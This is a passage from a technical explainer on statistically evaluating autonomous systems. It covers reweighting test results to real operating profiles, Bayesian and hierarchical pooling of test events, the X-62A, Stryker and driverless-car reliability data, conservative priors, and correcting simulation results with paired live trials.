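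Some trials also take more work than others. A person must reset the scene after each robot trial, and changing tasks may mean rearranging the objects or even swapping the robot. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore weigh the information they expect from a trial against the effort of running it. For the survey vehicle, four runs in one bay might be a better choice than two slightly more informative runs in different seas.

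### Getting back to the real success rate

Tests chosen because they are informative do not represent ordinary use. Suppose 90% of missions are easy and the vehicle succeeds in 98% of them, while 10% are hard and it succeeds in 60%. Its real success rate is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%

If testers split their tests equally between easy and hard missions, about 79% of the tests will succeed. That figure would differ from the vehicle's actual reliability by 15 percentage points, even if every test was perfectly realistic.

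Testers can correct for this by calculating each group's success rate, multiplying it by that group's share of the operating profile, and adding the results. This need not reduce precision. With 200 missions drawn at random from real use, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3.2 percentage points. With 100 easy and 100 hard missions, reweighted, it is about 2.6. The best division for estimating the overall rate is about 144 easy missions and 56 hard ones, which gives a margin of 2.4. The equal split estimates the overall rate slightly less precisely but gives much better information about the hard missions.

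Reweighting works only if the missions tested within each group are typical of the group. If an adversarial search picks the worst of the hard missions and the vehicle succeeds in only 30% of them, the formula gives 91.2% instead of 94.2%. If testers know how likely the search was to choose each mission, they can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each result by the mission's probability in real use divided by its probability of selection. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists importance sampling among the approaches that typically need detailed data or validated models.

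Weighting the results cannot make up for conditions that had no chance of being selected. In the test cycle, testers discard easy conditions, which may account for most real missions. If the vehicle's success rate in easy missions is 95% instead of the simulated 98%, its overall rate falls from 94.2% to 91.5%. The same three-point error in hard missions would change the overall rate by only 0.3 points.

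Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even full coverage of a chosen set of scenarios gives no estimate of the remaining risk, because it does not account for how often each scenario occurs. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many of those could improve safety less than fixing a few that each cause a failure every five years. Driving ordinary miles exposes the frequent faults, while searching for difficult scenarios can expose rare but deadly ones sooner. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their models that neither approach is always better.

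### When the operating profile is unknown

The weights can be uncertain too. Suppose a log of fifty missions contains five hard ones. At 95% confidence, the true share of hard missions could be from about 3% to 22%. The vehicle's overall success rate could then be from about 90% to 97%, even if the testers knew the 98% and 60% success rates exactly.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) carries this kind of uncertainty through to the final estimate. It studies teams of language-model agents, but the calculation applies to any system whose uses can be divided into groups. It estimates each group's share of use from a usage log and allows a range of prior beliefs about those shares, since a single prior is hard to defend when the log is short. A fleet can build a longer log after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes pooling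 the counts from all vehicles, because one vehicle would take too long to meet enough conditions.

Before release, testers can check how much their conclusions depend on the profile. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) shows with a numerical example that the best test plan for one assumed profile can do badly under another, and recommends a plan that does reasonably well across the plausible range. Testers can also publish the separate success rates with the average so that users can apply their own weights. In the example, the overall rate falls from 94.2% to 86.6% if 30% of missions are hard, and to 79% if half are.

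An enemy can change the profile deliberately. If the enemy learns that the survey vehicle misses mines under silt, it will lay more mines there. If the enemy can make every mission hard, the success rate drops to 60%, and it drops further if the enemy can find the worst conditions within the hard group. Testers then need adversarial search to estimate the worst case. The search gives an upper limit on worst-case performance, because the enemy may find worse conditions than the search did.

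### Flight tests of the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it, with safety pilots aboard who can take over. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it to test machine-learning agents in dogfights under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents went from simulated dogfights to controlling the real aircraft in less than three years, and first flew it in December 2022.

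By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights in three periods, reprogramming the agents almost daily, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose encounters with a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

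These flights were meant to show that a team can test such agents in the air without an accident, and they are good evidence of that. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that asking who won missed much of the point (Defense One, 2024). The flights are weak evidence that the agents are reliable, partly because the software changed almost every day. Even with unchanged software, 21 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13%.

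In September 2024 the school tested a safety filter that keeps the aircraft within set limits. Human pilots flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits, in a small live version of adversarial testing. The filter passed all 14 test points, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A tests still lacked, including real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Engineers often simulate the target or the sensor data to isolate one problem at a time, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In April 2026 tests, the team replaced the simulated data with readings from a real infrared sensor, which are noisier and often incomplete. Across eight flights, an AI agent used these readings to carry out 27 intercepts of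 a live T-38 jet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The announcement does not give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is also testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics's YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October and flew semi-autonomously on its first test (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

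A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on April 6, 2026. General Atomics traced the accident to an error in how the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and changed the software before resuming flights (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). The autopilot was a new design for the prototype (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Weight and balance are ordinary factors that testers can vary in a designed experiment, but the company has not said publicly which combinations it had tried.

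The tests then became more realistic. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that a YFQ-44A carried out a live-fire test against a simulated target in July. In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level orders, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to the same article. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans to include the drones in the Emerald Flag exercise, where testers could see how they work with crewed aircraft. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that by early December a YFQ-42 had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay.

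Both companies received production contracts in June, before the live-fire test and the F-22 demonstration, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The Air Force plans to use data from the F-22 flight in further software integration and developmental testing. These public accounts describe individual milestones but don't give the number of attempts, the success rate in each condition or the expected operating profile. An outsider would need all three to estimate how often the aircraft will succeed.

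## Pooling results from many test events

Suppose testers have run the survey vehicle past obstacles in three test events. It avoided them in 18 of 20 runs in March, 27 of 30 in May and 38 of 50 in July. The crew wants a single success rate, but several reasonable ways to calculate it give answers between 75% and 82%.

### Updating a success rate

In Bayesian statistics, a tester starts with a probability distribution, called the prior, that describes their beliefs about an unknown quantity, and revises it as data arrive. For a success rate p, the most convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

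If the true success rate is p, the probability of s successes and f failures is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^f. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this probability, which gives

p^(a+s−1) × (1−p)^(b+f−1)

The updated distribution is also a beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + f), so the tester only has to add the number of successes, s, to a and the number of failures, f, to b. Updating after every event gives the same result as updating once at the end.

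Starting from the uniform prior, the three events give these results:

| Method | Distribution | Mean | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all three events | Beta(84, 18) | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Use July only | Beta(39, 13) | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| Count March and May at half weight | Beta(61.5, 15.5) | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.88 |

Full pooling gives the narrowest range because it uses the most data. The narrower range is an advantage only if all three events measured the same thing.

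### Why the events differ

The vehicle succeeded in 90% of its runs in March and May, but only 76% in July. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If the vehicle, the conditions and the scoring were the same throughout, the testers should pool all the runs and report 82%.

If engineers rewrote the planner in June, July alone is the safer basis, because the March and May results describe the old software.

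If the sea was rougher in July, all three answers could be wrong. Suppose 25 of the 50 July runs were in a strong current and the vehicle succeeded in 15 of them, compared with 23 of the 25 runs in calm water. The testers can pool the calm runs from all three events, which gives 68 successes in 75 runs, or 91%. The success rate in strong currents is 60%. Weighting these two rates by the operating profile gives an overall rate of about 88% if one mission in ten meets a strong current, and 75% if half of them do. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each situation, instead of one global rate, for safety-relevant machine-learning components.

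The scoring could also have changed. If testers counted a light scrape as a success in March and as a failure in July, they need to use the logs to rescore all the runs by the same rule.

A statistical test that finds no difference between the events isn't enough to justify pooling their results, because such tests often miss real differences when samples are small. If the true success rates were 90% and 76%, a comparison of fifty runs with fifty runs would fail to detect the difference about half the time. A panel of the US National Research Council gave a similar warning in *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* (2004). Testers therefore also need an engineering reason to believe that the events are alike.

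### Estimating the variation between events

Often the events are similar but not identical, and nobody can name all the differences. A hierarchical model gives each event its own success rate and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution:

successes in event i ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

pᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here nᵢ is the number of runs, μ is the average success rate across events of this kind, and τ measures how much the true rate varies from one event to another. In practice, statisticians usually apply the normal distribution to the log-odds of success, so that the rate stays between 0 and 1. The simpler version is enough to show what the model does. Its estimate for each event is approximately

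wᵢ × (observed rate in event i) + (1 − wᵢ) × μ, where wᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)

The term σᵢ² is the variance due to chance within the event. For July it is about 0.83 × 0.17 / 50, or 0.0028. If τ is zero, the July result gets no separate weight, and the July estimate is the pooled rate of 83%. (This is one point higher than in the table because it leaves out the uniform prior.) If τ is 5 percentage points, the estimate is 80%, and if τ is 10 points, it is 78%. As τ grows further, the estimate approaches the 76% the testers observed.

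The testers can use a standard calculation to estimate τ from the data at about 6 percentage points, but three events provide very little information about it. The same results are compatible with no variation, or with several times that estimate. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the testers assume about τ, perhaps from their experience with similar vehicles.

The model also gives a more realistic forecast for the next event. If μ is 85% and τ is 10 points, the true success rate in the next event could plausibly be as low as 65%, even if the testers knew μ exactly. The range of 74% to 89% from full pooling leaves out this variation between events.

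### Discounting older results

A power prior keeps the older results but reduces their weight. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those results for each possible value of p, to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

posterior(p) ∝ L(p | new data) × L(p | old data)^a₀ × π₀(p)

The last term is the prior before any tests. For success counts, the result is Beta(a + s + a₀s₀, b + f + a₀f₀), where s₀ and f₀ are the old successes and failures. Setting a₀ to 0 discards the old data, and setting it to 1 pools them fully with the new data. The half weight in the table is a₀ = 0.5, which makes the 50 runs from March and May count as 25.

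Usually the analyst sets the discount. *hdbayes* (2025), a statistical software package, lets the user choose a separate one for each older data set, so the May results could count for more than those from March. If the contract requires a mean success rate of 80%, the survey vehicle passes with any a₀ above 0.52 and fails with any lower value. Testers should therefore agree on the discount before they see the results, and they shouldn't leave it to the manufacturer.

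One way to justify a discount is to work backwards from the variation between events, since *ANPP* (2024) describes a mathematical link between a₀ and the variance in a hierarchical model. With one old data set of n₀ runs and a normal approximation, the link is

a₀ = 1 / (1 + 2n₀τ²/v)

where v is the variance of a single run, here 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14. Counting fifty old runs at half weight amounts to assuming that the true rate varies by about 4 percentage points between events. If it varies by 10 points, a₀ falls to 0.12, and the fifty old runs are worth only six new ones.

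Analysts can also give a₀ its own prior and estimate it from how well the old and new data agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves, however, that the estimate can never reach complete pooling, even when the data sets agree and are very large. *ANPP* cites a result that any discrepancy between the data sets eventually drives the estimated weight to zero. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) instead derives the discount that gives the best predictions under a standard scoring rule, and that discount gives fully compatible old data full weight. Testers still have to find out whether a disagreement comes from the water, the software or the scoring, because each calls for a different correction.

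### The Stryker vehicles

The Stryker is a wheeled armoured vehicle. The US Army uses several versions of it, all built on a common chassis. It has a human driver, but pooling its test results poses the same problem as pooling those of an autonomous vehicle.

The National Research Council panel concluded that the Army's planned operational test of the Stryker would include too few trials to guide the production decision by the usual statistical standards. It suspected that the same was true of most major weapons programmes. It advised the Army to add data from developmental tests, training, field use and similar systems, and urged the Department of Defense to fund an archive for them. Some data are easier to combine than others. Whether a Stryker fits aboard a C-130 transport aircraft doesn't depend on the test, but survivability and effectiveness typically depend on the situation, according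 to the National Academies report. The panel also found no clear evidence that the military test agencies had the statistical expertise for this work.

*Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, by Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, applied part of this advice to 2003 test data on eight versions of the vehicle. In developmental testing, the vehicles drove 192,793 miles and had 131 system aborts, which are failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service. The two-week operational test, which used operators representative of those in the field, added 66,749 miles and 68 aborts. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between aborts.

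The standard military analysis used only the operational data and treated each version separately. The commander's vehicles drove a total of 8,494 miles with one abort, so the estimated average was 8,494 miles between aborts, with a 95% interval of 1,525 to 335,495 miles. No single commander's vehicle drove more than about 2,000 miles in that test, and the average estimated from the developmental data was about 2,200 miles.

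Dickinson and colleagues built a hierarchical model of the distance t between failures:

developmental test: t ~ Weibull(ηⱼ, β)

operational test: t ~ Weibull(δηⱼ, β)

The typical distance for version j is ηⱼ, and the values for all eight versions come from one common distribution. The Weibull distribution allows the risk of failure to rise or fall with the distance driven since the last failure. The factor δ is the change between the two kinds of test and is the same for every version. The analysts estimated δ at 0.83, with a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.26.

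These are the estimated average miles between aborts in operational testing for five of the versions, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Version | Operational aborts | Operational data alone | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer squad vehicle | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |
| Reconnaissance vehicle | 2 | 2,687 (743 to 22,187) | 2,130 (1,038 to 4,185) |
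| Commander's vehicle | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Medical evacuation vehicle | 0 | at least 657 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |

Pooling helped most for vehicles with few failures. The interval for the commander's vehicle narrowed from about 334,000 miles to about 4,100, and the interval for the reconnaissance vehicle narrowed from about 21,400 miles to about 3,100. The medical evacuation vehicle had no developmental data and no failures, so its estimate depends almost entirely on its similarity to the other versions.

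The infantry carrier's interval widened from 614 miles to 1,096, and the engineer squad vehicle's also widened. Part of the change in all these widths arose because the operational-only analysis assumed a constant risk of failure and the pooled model did not. When Dickinson and colleagues ran the pooled model with a constant risk, the intervals still narrowed for the versions with few failures, so pooling did help narrow those intervals.

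The shift in the estimates matters more than the widths of the intervals. The infantry carrier's estimate rose from below the 1,000-mile requirement to above it. In the raw data, the carrier averaged 1,580 miles between aborts in developmental testing and 857 in the operational test, a fall of 46%. For the engineer squad vehicle the fall was 60%. The model uses a single δ for all versions, which allows for a fall of only 17%, partly because some other versions did no worse in the operational test. If soldiers' use was harder on the carrier and the engineer vehicle, the pooled figures overstate the reliability of both. Analysts could examine this by giving each version its own δ, though this would widen the intervals.

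### Systems repaired between tests

During development, engineers look for the cause of each failure and try to remove it. Early results then understate the reliability of the current system, and a growth curve is a way to use them without treating them as current. A common form is

N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures by the time the system has run for t hours. The constant λ sets the scale, and β (unrelated to the one in the Stryker model) describes the trend. If β is below 1, failures become less frequent. If it equals 1, the failure rate is constant, and above 1 the system is getting worse.

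With λ = 1 and β = 0.6, the expected number of failures in 1,000 hours is 1,000^0.6, or about 63. That is an average of 16 hours between failures. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve:

λβt^(β−1) = 0.6 × 1,000^(−0.4) = 0.038 failures an hour

The current mean time between failures is therefore about 26 hours. A tester who pooled all 1,000 hours as if nothing had changed would understate it by 40%. Managers can also use the curve to plan. Under these assumptions, the mean time between failures would double to 53 hours after a total of about 5,700 hours of testing.

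The curve describes reliability under the conditions of the tests that produced it. Dickinson and colleagues note that the reliability of a typical military vehicle drops by 20% to 50% in operational testing. A drop of that size would reduce the 26 hours to between 13 and 21. An unexpected drop could be expensive, since a defence system must normally meet its key requirements in an operational test before full-rate production, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains.

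Driverless cars provide public data for this kind of analysis. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report disengagements, in which the car or its safety driver ends autonomous driving because something has failed or to keep people safe. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. They modelled each car's expected disengagements per day as its daily mileage multiplied by a rate that could change over time. They fitted three growth curves from software engineering and a flexible curve that can follow less regular trends.

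| Company | Miles (thousands) | Disengagements | Average per 1,000 miles | Trend over the two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710 | 224 | 0.08 | From about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 1,279 | 154 | 0.12 | From about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 191 | 43 | 0.23 | From about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 98 | 58 | 0.59 | Constant at about 0.6 |

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks because all of its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. Hong and colleagues also tested for differences between cars within each company and found almost no sign of them, so they could pool the data from each company's fleet.

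The falling disengagement rates are reasonable evidence that the technology was maturing, but poor evidence about crashes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which includes a new analysis of the California data, stresses that a disengagement is not a crash. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that the trend can mislead. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have coped. As the cars improve, drivers may trust them more, pay less attention and miss real dangers, which would reduce disengagements without making anyone safer. A company can also improve its figure by aiming to reduce disengagements instead of hazards.

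Zhao and colleagues also object to using any extrapolated trend as proof of safety. An update can make a system worse, even after a long series of improvements. A smooth curve fitted to earlier failures will keep falling until the next failure, when the faulty version is already on the road.

### Rare failures and the choice of prior

The prior usually has little effect on the result when a test produces dozens of failures, but it can decide the result when there are none. In an example from the National Research Council panel, a weapon is tested in twenty trials. Experts expected it to fail about 5% of the time and almost certainly no more than 25%, which the panel expressed as a Beta(2, 38) prior for the failure rate. If the weapon never fails in the test, the updated distribution is Beta(2, 58), which puts the failure rate below 7.8% with 95% probability. The test results alone would rule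 out only rates above 14%.

But the prior carries as much weight as forty trials, twice the size of the test. If the weapon fails in ten of its twenty trials, the updated distribution is Beta(12, 48), whose mean of 20% is still closer to the experts' estimate than to the 50% failure rate in the test. The panel advised trying a range of plausible priors and, after a result like this one, examining how the experts arrived at theirs.

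Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger by asking the assessor for less. Instead of a complete prior, the assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, these are that the failure rate X meets an engineering goal ε with probability θ, and that it can't be lower than some physical minimum:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_min) = 1

Infinitely many priors satisfy both conditions. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that X is no higher than some required bound p. If there have been no failures, the worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε, so that the good systems are only just good enough. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

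θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to fatal accidents. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the hypothetical manufacturer in their example aims to make cars a hundred times safer. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The classical zero-failure calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who was 90% confident before road testing that the cars met the manufacturer's goal needs 69 million, while one who was 10% confident needs 476 million.

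Under the formula, the number of miles required depends heavily on θ. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as in the classical calculation. One who starts at 95% needs none, because they already believe what the road test was supposed to show. The mathematics protects against unintended assumptions, but it can't establish whether the 90% was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on safety subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a stop, and on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks.

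A prior that looks neutral can also add a lot of confidence that no evidence supports. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who wants a 99% probability that safety software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. They then kept only two facts from the uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in a million and the probability that it is below 1 in 10,000, and used the worst prior consistent with both. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's shape between those points, and people tend to choose that shape for convenience.

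The method also applies to pooling. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, and the manufacturer wants to make the same safety claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the old miles count in full and the cars need no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the cars need about 19 million more miles in the new city, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the 69 million required in the first city because the assessor had strong evidence about the cars' safety there, but for the new city has only a comparison that might be wrong.

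*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a less extreme example, in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Because adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor is evaluating the claim that the car fails in no more than 1 scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in that claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, a discount similar to a power prior with a₀ = 0.12. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

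In all of these results, a prior that is conservative for one question may be optimistic for another, so an assessor who finds the worst case for a bound on the failure rate can't reuse it to predict the average number of failures. Zhao and colleagues show that errors of this kind always make the system look better than the evidence justifies. Whether a result is conservative also depends on the model of the tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the assessor has even some doubt that the tests are independent, a growing record without failures can eventually reduce confidence, because a very long run without failures may only show that the tests keep repeating one another.

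Missing details in the failure log can do similar damage. A car's safety monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper on such logs considers a monitor that makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who accounts for the two types of error needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who only counts failures would ask for about a thousandth of that and believe they were being careful. The evidence that the monitor was good may have implied that one type of error was almost impossible, so an assessor who only counts failures greatly underestimates how much a single error of that type weakens the case. If the log doesn't give the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of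 errors and using the lowest confidence.

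## Joining simulated and live results

Suppose the survey vehicle avoids obstacles in 32 of 40 live trials, or 80%, and in 9,000 of 10,000 simulated ones, or 90%. Pooling all 10,040 runs as if they were alike would give a success rate of 90%, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. The live trials would barely affect that figure, even though only they took place in the sea.

Simulation offers more coverage but less fidelity than live testing, so the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* treats it as a complement and warns against relying on it too heavily. Testers can combine the two during a test, by mixing real and simulated elements, or afterwards, by using live results to correct the simulated ones.

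### Live, virtual and constructive elements

Military testers sort the elements of a test into three types. A live element is a real system in a real place, such as the survey vehicle in a bay. A virtual element is a simulated system with a real person at the controls, such as a ferry that a captain steers from a console on shore. In a constructive element, the system and any people are all simulated, as when a program moves thirty fishing boats around the bay.

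One test can include all three. If the testers feed the ferry and the boats into the vehicle's software as artificial sonar echoes, they can test how it surfaces in heavy traffic without endangering anyone. They learn how the vehicle's fins and thrusters cope with sudden changes of course in real water, but not whether its sonar would have detected a real ferry or how the ferry's wake would have pushed it.

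The guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. The live element can be a stand-in for the final machine. For example, software for a new combat aircraft might move from simulated physics to a small drone, then to the X-62A, and finally to its own airframe.

Mixed tests lose some of the speed of simulation because a real vehicle cannot run faster than real time. Pure simulation can be slow too, because some autonomy software works properly only in real time. At that speed, a thousand of the vehicle's surveys would take almost a year on one computer. Mixed tests also need consistent times and positions across their elements. If the ferry moves at 10 metres a second and its position arrives half a second late, the vehicle reacts to a ferry that is five metres out of place.

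### Validating a simulation

To validate a simulation, testers check whether it matches reality closely enough for a stated use. A simulation accurate enough to compare two search patterns may be too crude to predict how close the vehicle will pass to a wreck. Testers therefore need to decide on the use, the quantities to compare and the acceptable error before they look at the results.

The most direct check is a paired run. Testers record the current, silt and obstacle positions during a live run, reproduce them in the simulation and compare the two outcomes. Any difference comes from errors in the simulation, errors in the recorded conditions, or chance.

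A simulation can match the average live result and still mispredict how often the vehicle fails. Suppose the vehicle must arrive within 15 metres of its starting point, and both live and simulated runs end 10 metres from it on average. If the standard deviation is 2 metres in simulation and 6 metres at sea, and the distances are normally distributed, the simulation predicts that 0.6% of arrivals will fall outside the limit, when the real figure is 20%. The guidebook therefore tells testers to compare variability as well as means. They should also compare individual cases, because a simulation and a vehicle could each succeed in 32 of 40 cases and fail in entirely different ones.

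Detailed simulations can be slow, so testers often fit a surrogate model to their results and use that instead. They hold back some simulated runs to check whether the surrogate has overfitted, that is, matched the noise in the runs used to build it. They also examine the residuals, the differences between its predictions and the simulated results. If the residuals grow with the current, the surrogate has missed some effect of the current.

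Testers can then analyse the live and simulated runs together:

result = effect of the conditions + L × (a + b × current)

L is 1 for a live run and 0 for a simulated one. The constant a is the gap between live and simulated results in still water, and b is how much that gap changes as the current strengthens. If b is large, testers need more live runs in strong currents.

A simulation that matches live runs in the tested conditions may not match them elsewhere. For example, water may form eddies behind a wreck only when the current exceeds a certain speed, so a simulation without eddies would match every live run below that speed. Two errors can also cancel out. A simulation that understates both the vehicle's drag and its thrust can predict its cruising speed correctly but overstate the distance it needs to stop. Even within the tested range, if 40 randomly chosen pairs of simulated and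 live runs all agree, the disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

### The paired correction

Now suppose the testers simulate the same 40 cases that they tested live, and the simulated vehicle succeeds in 34 of them, or 85%. Its success rate over all 10,000 cases is 90%, so the 40 live cases appear to have been 5 points harder than average. The testers can adjust the live result accordingly:

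0.80 + (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.85

They could equally start from the simulated 90% and subtract the 5 points by which the simulation overstated success in the paired cases.

A more general version gives the adjustment a weight, β:

estimate = live mean + β × (mean of all simulated cases − simulated mean in the live cases)

The simulation has no effect when β = 0. The example above uses β = 1. Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method from machine learning, originally used a weight of 1. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose the weight from the data.

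The method requires testers to draw the live cases from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The two simulated means then have the same expected value, so the adjustment averages to zero. A bad simulation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Test teams often break this condition. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that teams tend to collect real data in interesting or safety-critical scenarios. The same problem arises if testers choose live runs only from conditions where the simulation gave uncertain results. Suppose the simulation overstates success by 5 points in those conditions but by only 1 point overall. The correction would subtract 5 points from the overall simulated success rate of 90%, giving 85% instead of 89%. The testers could still use these runs to estimate the success rate within the uncertain conditions.

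### What the correction is worth

Let σ_F and σ_G be the standard deviations of the live and simulated results, ρ the correlation between them in paired cases, and n the number of live trials. With a very large number of simulated cases, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_F² − 2βρσ_Fσ_G + β²σ_G²) / n

This is smallest when β = ρσ_F/σ_G, which gives

(1 − ρ²) × σ_F² / n

The variance from n live trials alone is σ_F²/n. Adding the simulation multiplies this variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and live results. With a correlation of 0.7, that factor is 0.51, so each live trial reduces the variance about as much as two would without the simulation.

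| Correlation | Number of live trials that 40 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 211 |

In the example, suppose the vehicle and the simulation both succeed in 31 cases and both fail in 5. Only the simulation succeeds in 3 cases, and only the vehicle succeeds in 1. The correlation is then 0.67 and the best weight is 0.75, which gives an estimate of 84%. The margin of error falls from 12.4 points to 9.3, about what it would be if the testers had run 72 live trials.

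Running more simulations would hardly reduce the variance. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance into one term that shrinks with more simulated cases and another that shrinks with more live ones. With 10,000 simulated cases and a weight of 1, the simulation term is less than half a percent of the total.

The correction can also increase the variance. With a weight of 1 and equal standard deviations, this happens if the correlation is below 0.5, and the variance doubles if the correlation is zero. Choosing the weight from the data reduces this risk, but testers then have to estimate it from a small sample. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that for normally distributed results, the correction with an estimated weight improves on live data alone only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.16 for 40 live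 trials and 0.35 for ten.

Testers rarely know the correlation precisely. If 40 pairs show a correlation of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be from 0.5 to 0.83, so the 40 trials could be worth from 53 to almost 130 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

Paired runs provide little evidence about rare failures. If 300 live trials and their simulated counterparts all succeed, the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulation's overall failure rate, perhaps one in 10,000. But the live trials alone rule out only failure rates above 1%.

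### Experiments with cars and robots

Luo, Yang and colleagues tested the method on a driverless car, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They estimated the car's average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections from 138 real events, a simulated version of each, and 781 further simulated events. Live data alone would have required 807 real events for an equally narrow interval. The simulator worked from recordings of the same events, which probably helps explain the correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real results. The result concerns an average distance and does not show that simulation can replace five-sixths of the driving needed to estimate a crash rate.

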